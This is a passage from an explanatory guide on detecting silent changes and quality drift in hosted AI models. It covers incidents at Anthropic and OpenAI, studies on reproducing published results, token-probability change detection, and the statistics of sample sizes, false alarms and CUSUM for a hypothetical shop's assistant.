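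Companies that rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm may face more changes, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. Two hosts declined to give Chauvin and colleagues any details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. System prompts can also change without warning. Three times in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with an altered system prompt. The developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.

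### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, three faults in its servers had overlapped.

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

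In late August, a wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as a Thai word in an English answer. At about the same time, new code exposed a bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The bug depended on details such as the batch size and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic didn't say how many requests these two faults affected, and its figures for the routing fault count misdirected requests rather than bad answers.

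Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also relied too much on noisy evaluations. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also very hard to detect from an average score. Even if it made all of those answers wrong, a score of 95% would fall only to about 94.2%, and an evaluator would need roughly 12,500 graded answers from before the fault appeared and as many from after to detect the drop reliably. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

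### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the next such incident, the faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes, each meant as an improvement:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned less by default, to save time | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
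| The software cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| A line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Scores dropped by 3% on one evaluation |

Companies that used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. A test of the model alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

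Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the complaints at first. The line about length had passed several weeks of testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from staff. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 session files and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but it shows that records of an agent's actions can reveal a change even when nobody has graded the results.

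*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, repeatedly summarising long conversations reduced accuracy, and a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more tools to the agent over time, and the team's tests favoured simpler set-ups. Some of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the agent.

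### Repeating a study later

Changes in commercial models also make published results hard to check. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to include everything needed to repeat the work. Only five of the 18 could be run, and the researchers partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three.

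Some of the differences were large. One article had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. In 15 new runs, the 95% interval for this figure was 45.6% to 55.3%. Another article had found that a prompting method improved summaries of Python and PHP code, but in the new runs it made them worse.

Changing models account for only part of this. Fifty of the 85 articles had missing or badly incomplete code or data, which can happen in any field. The article on translation didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The problem specific to commercial models was that providers had withdrawn some, which affected five of the 18 articles.

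*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. The prediction error shifted sharply within one day in November 2024, when an endpoint changed, so the same test run a day earlier would have given a noticeably different result.

### Four ways to watch a live system

The shop can run a fixed set of questions repeatedly, so that a shift in customers' interests can't affect the score. The test should go through the same prompt, tools and servers that customers use, or it would miss faults like those in Claude Code.

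GardenBench has just over 100 tests, which cost less than $50 to run on all its models. In two weeks of daily runs in August 2026, the top three models often swapped places in the rankings. An earlier trial in July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had worsened within days, and OpenAI reported a change to the model on 29 July.

Small changes in score on such a test mean little, though. If the variance within questions were 0.03, as in the earlier example of the shop's assistant, two daily runs of 105 questions could easily differ by 4.7 points with no change in the model, so the swaps at the top may be mostly noise. Some of the changes could also come from the hidden dates that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied.

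A fixed set also doesn't cover questions customers have only recently started to ask. The shop can cover those by grading a random sample of real traffic. Scoring each kind of question separately keeps a change in the mix from looking like a change in the assistant. If the grader is a rented model, it may change too. The shop can check for this by having it regrade a few hundred old answers every month and seeing whether the grades change.

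User reports were the first sign of trouble in both Anthropic incidents. They draw on all the traffic instead of a sample, so they are sensitive to small changes in quality. Suppose one in 200 customers who get a bad answer complains. At 95% good answers, the shop would receive about 25 complaints a day, and at 93% about 35. The difference would be fairly clear within a few days. But a news story that made customers twice as likely to complain would raise complaints more than this fall in quality. Reports are most useful when the company can trace them, as OpenAI did when it linked complaints about Codex to the hardware that had handled each conversation.

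The shop can also compare outputs over time without grading them. It might track the length of answers, the share of questions it passes to staff and the number of tool calls. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two standard measures for this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits quantities such as length, and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Population Stability Index suits categories:

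$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i-b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

Here $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the shares of outputs in category $i$ before and after. Suppose the assistant used to answer 90% of questions, pass 8% to staff and refuse 2%, and the shares are now 85%, 10% and 5%. The index is 0.035, well below the 0.1 that many analysts treat as the start of a meaningful change, even though refusals have more than doubled. A single summary figure can hide such a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which one measure of a model's bias halved over time while a related one stayed exactly the same.

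#### Detecting a changed model from one token

In their hourly checks, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared averages over successive groups of 24 readings. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 mathematics questions.

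Most endpoints don't reveal their token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without them. It uses short prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so a model at temperature zero sometimes replies with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the near-tie, and the model then always gives the same reply. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The host's public log confirmed that at one of them, requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

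These methods detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. They can also miss faults that affect only part of the traffic. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests at random, an hourly check would encounter it about once every five days, and one odd reading would barely change the average. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the related case where a provider secretly uses a compressed model for some requests. Its test requires the auditor to have a faithful copy of the original model, so it works only for open-weight models.

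When the shop itself plans a change, it can get clearer evidence of the effect by randomly assigning customers to the old and new versions over the same days. Both versions then receive a similar mix of questions and attacks, so any lasting difference between them probably comes from the change.

### How many answers the shop must grade

To detect a fall in the share of good answers from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the shop needs about this many graded answers in each period:

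$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The factor of 7.85, as in Miller's formula, gives an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers in each period.

| Fall from 95% to | Graded answers in each period | Days at 100 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8,200 | 82 |
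| 93% | 2,200 | 22 |
| 90% | 430 | 5 |
| 85% | 140 | 2 |

If the shop grades 100 answers a day, it needs 22 days of data to detect a fall from 95% to 93% good answers. By then, about 44,000 more customers have had a bad answer because of the fall. If the shop already knows the earlier rate precisely from a long record, about 1,030 new graded answers are enough. Grading errors increase the number needed. With a grader that catches 90% of bad answers and passes 97% of good ones, the shop needs about 3,900 graded answers from before the fall and as many from after it.

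A fixed set of questions can detect a change with fewer answers because the difficulty of the questions stays the same. If the variance within questions is 0.03, running the shop's 500 questions three times before a change and three times after would detect a 2-point fall in the score on those questions. It wouldn't show whether the score on customers' questions had fallen as much.

### False alarms from frequent checks

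When nothing has changed, a check at the 5% significance level still raises an alarm one time in 20. A team that checks daily would get about 18 false alarms a year, and one that checks hourly would get about 438. In a month of independent daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If the team checks 20 kinds of question separately, each round of checks will produce one false alarm on average.

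Staff who investigate a false alarm every few weeks may start to ignore all alarms. The shop could require a difference of three standard errors, which cuts false alarms from daily checks to about one a year. To keep the same 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 93%, it would need about 4,200 answers in each period instead of 2,200. Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter limit of 12 standard deviations for their hourly checks, and accepted that they would miss small changes.

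The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method makes better use of a steady stream of grades. The shop expects five bad answers in a daily sample of 100. Each day it subtracts six from the number of bad answers and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. While the true average is five, the total keeps returning to zero. If the average rises to seven, the total grows by about one a day until it reaches a limit that triggers an alarm. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

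### Failures that monitoring cannot see

All these methods depend on a failure leaving a trace that someone recognises. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that sale shoes can't be returned, the customer may keep a pair that doesn't fit and never complain. The grader may miss the mistake too, especially if it hasn't been given the shop's returns policy. A successful fraud can look like good service, with a polite conversation, a quick refund and a satisfied customer.

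Even a large sample can also miss rare failures. If one answer in 100,000 reveals another customer's address, the shop has about one such case a day, but a daily sample of 100 answers would include one only about once every three years.

Monitoring also can't detect an attack before someone tries it, and the first sign of a new attack may be missing money. The shop could limit the loss by capping the total the assistant can refund in a day without human approval.
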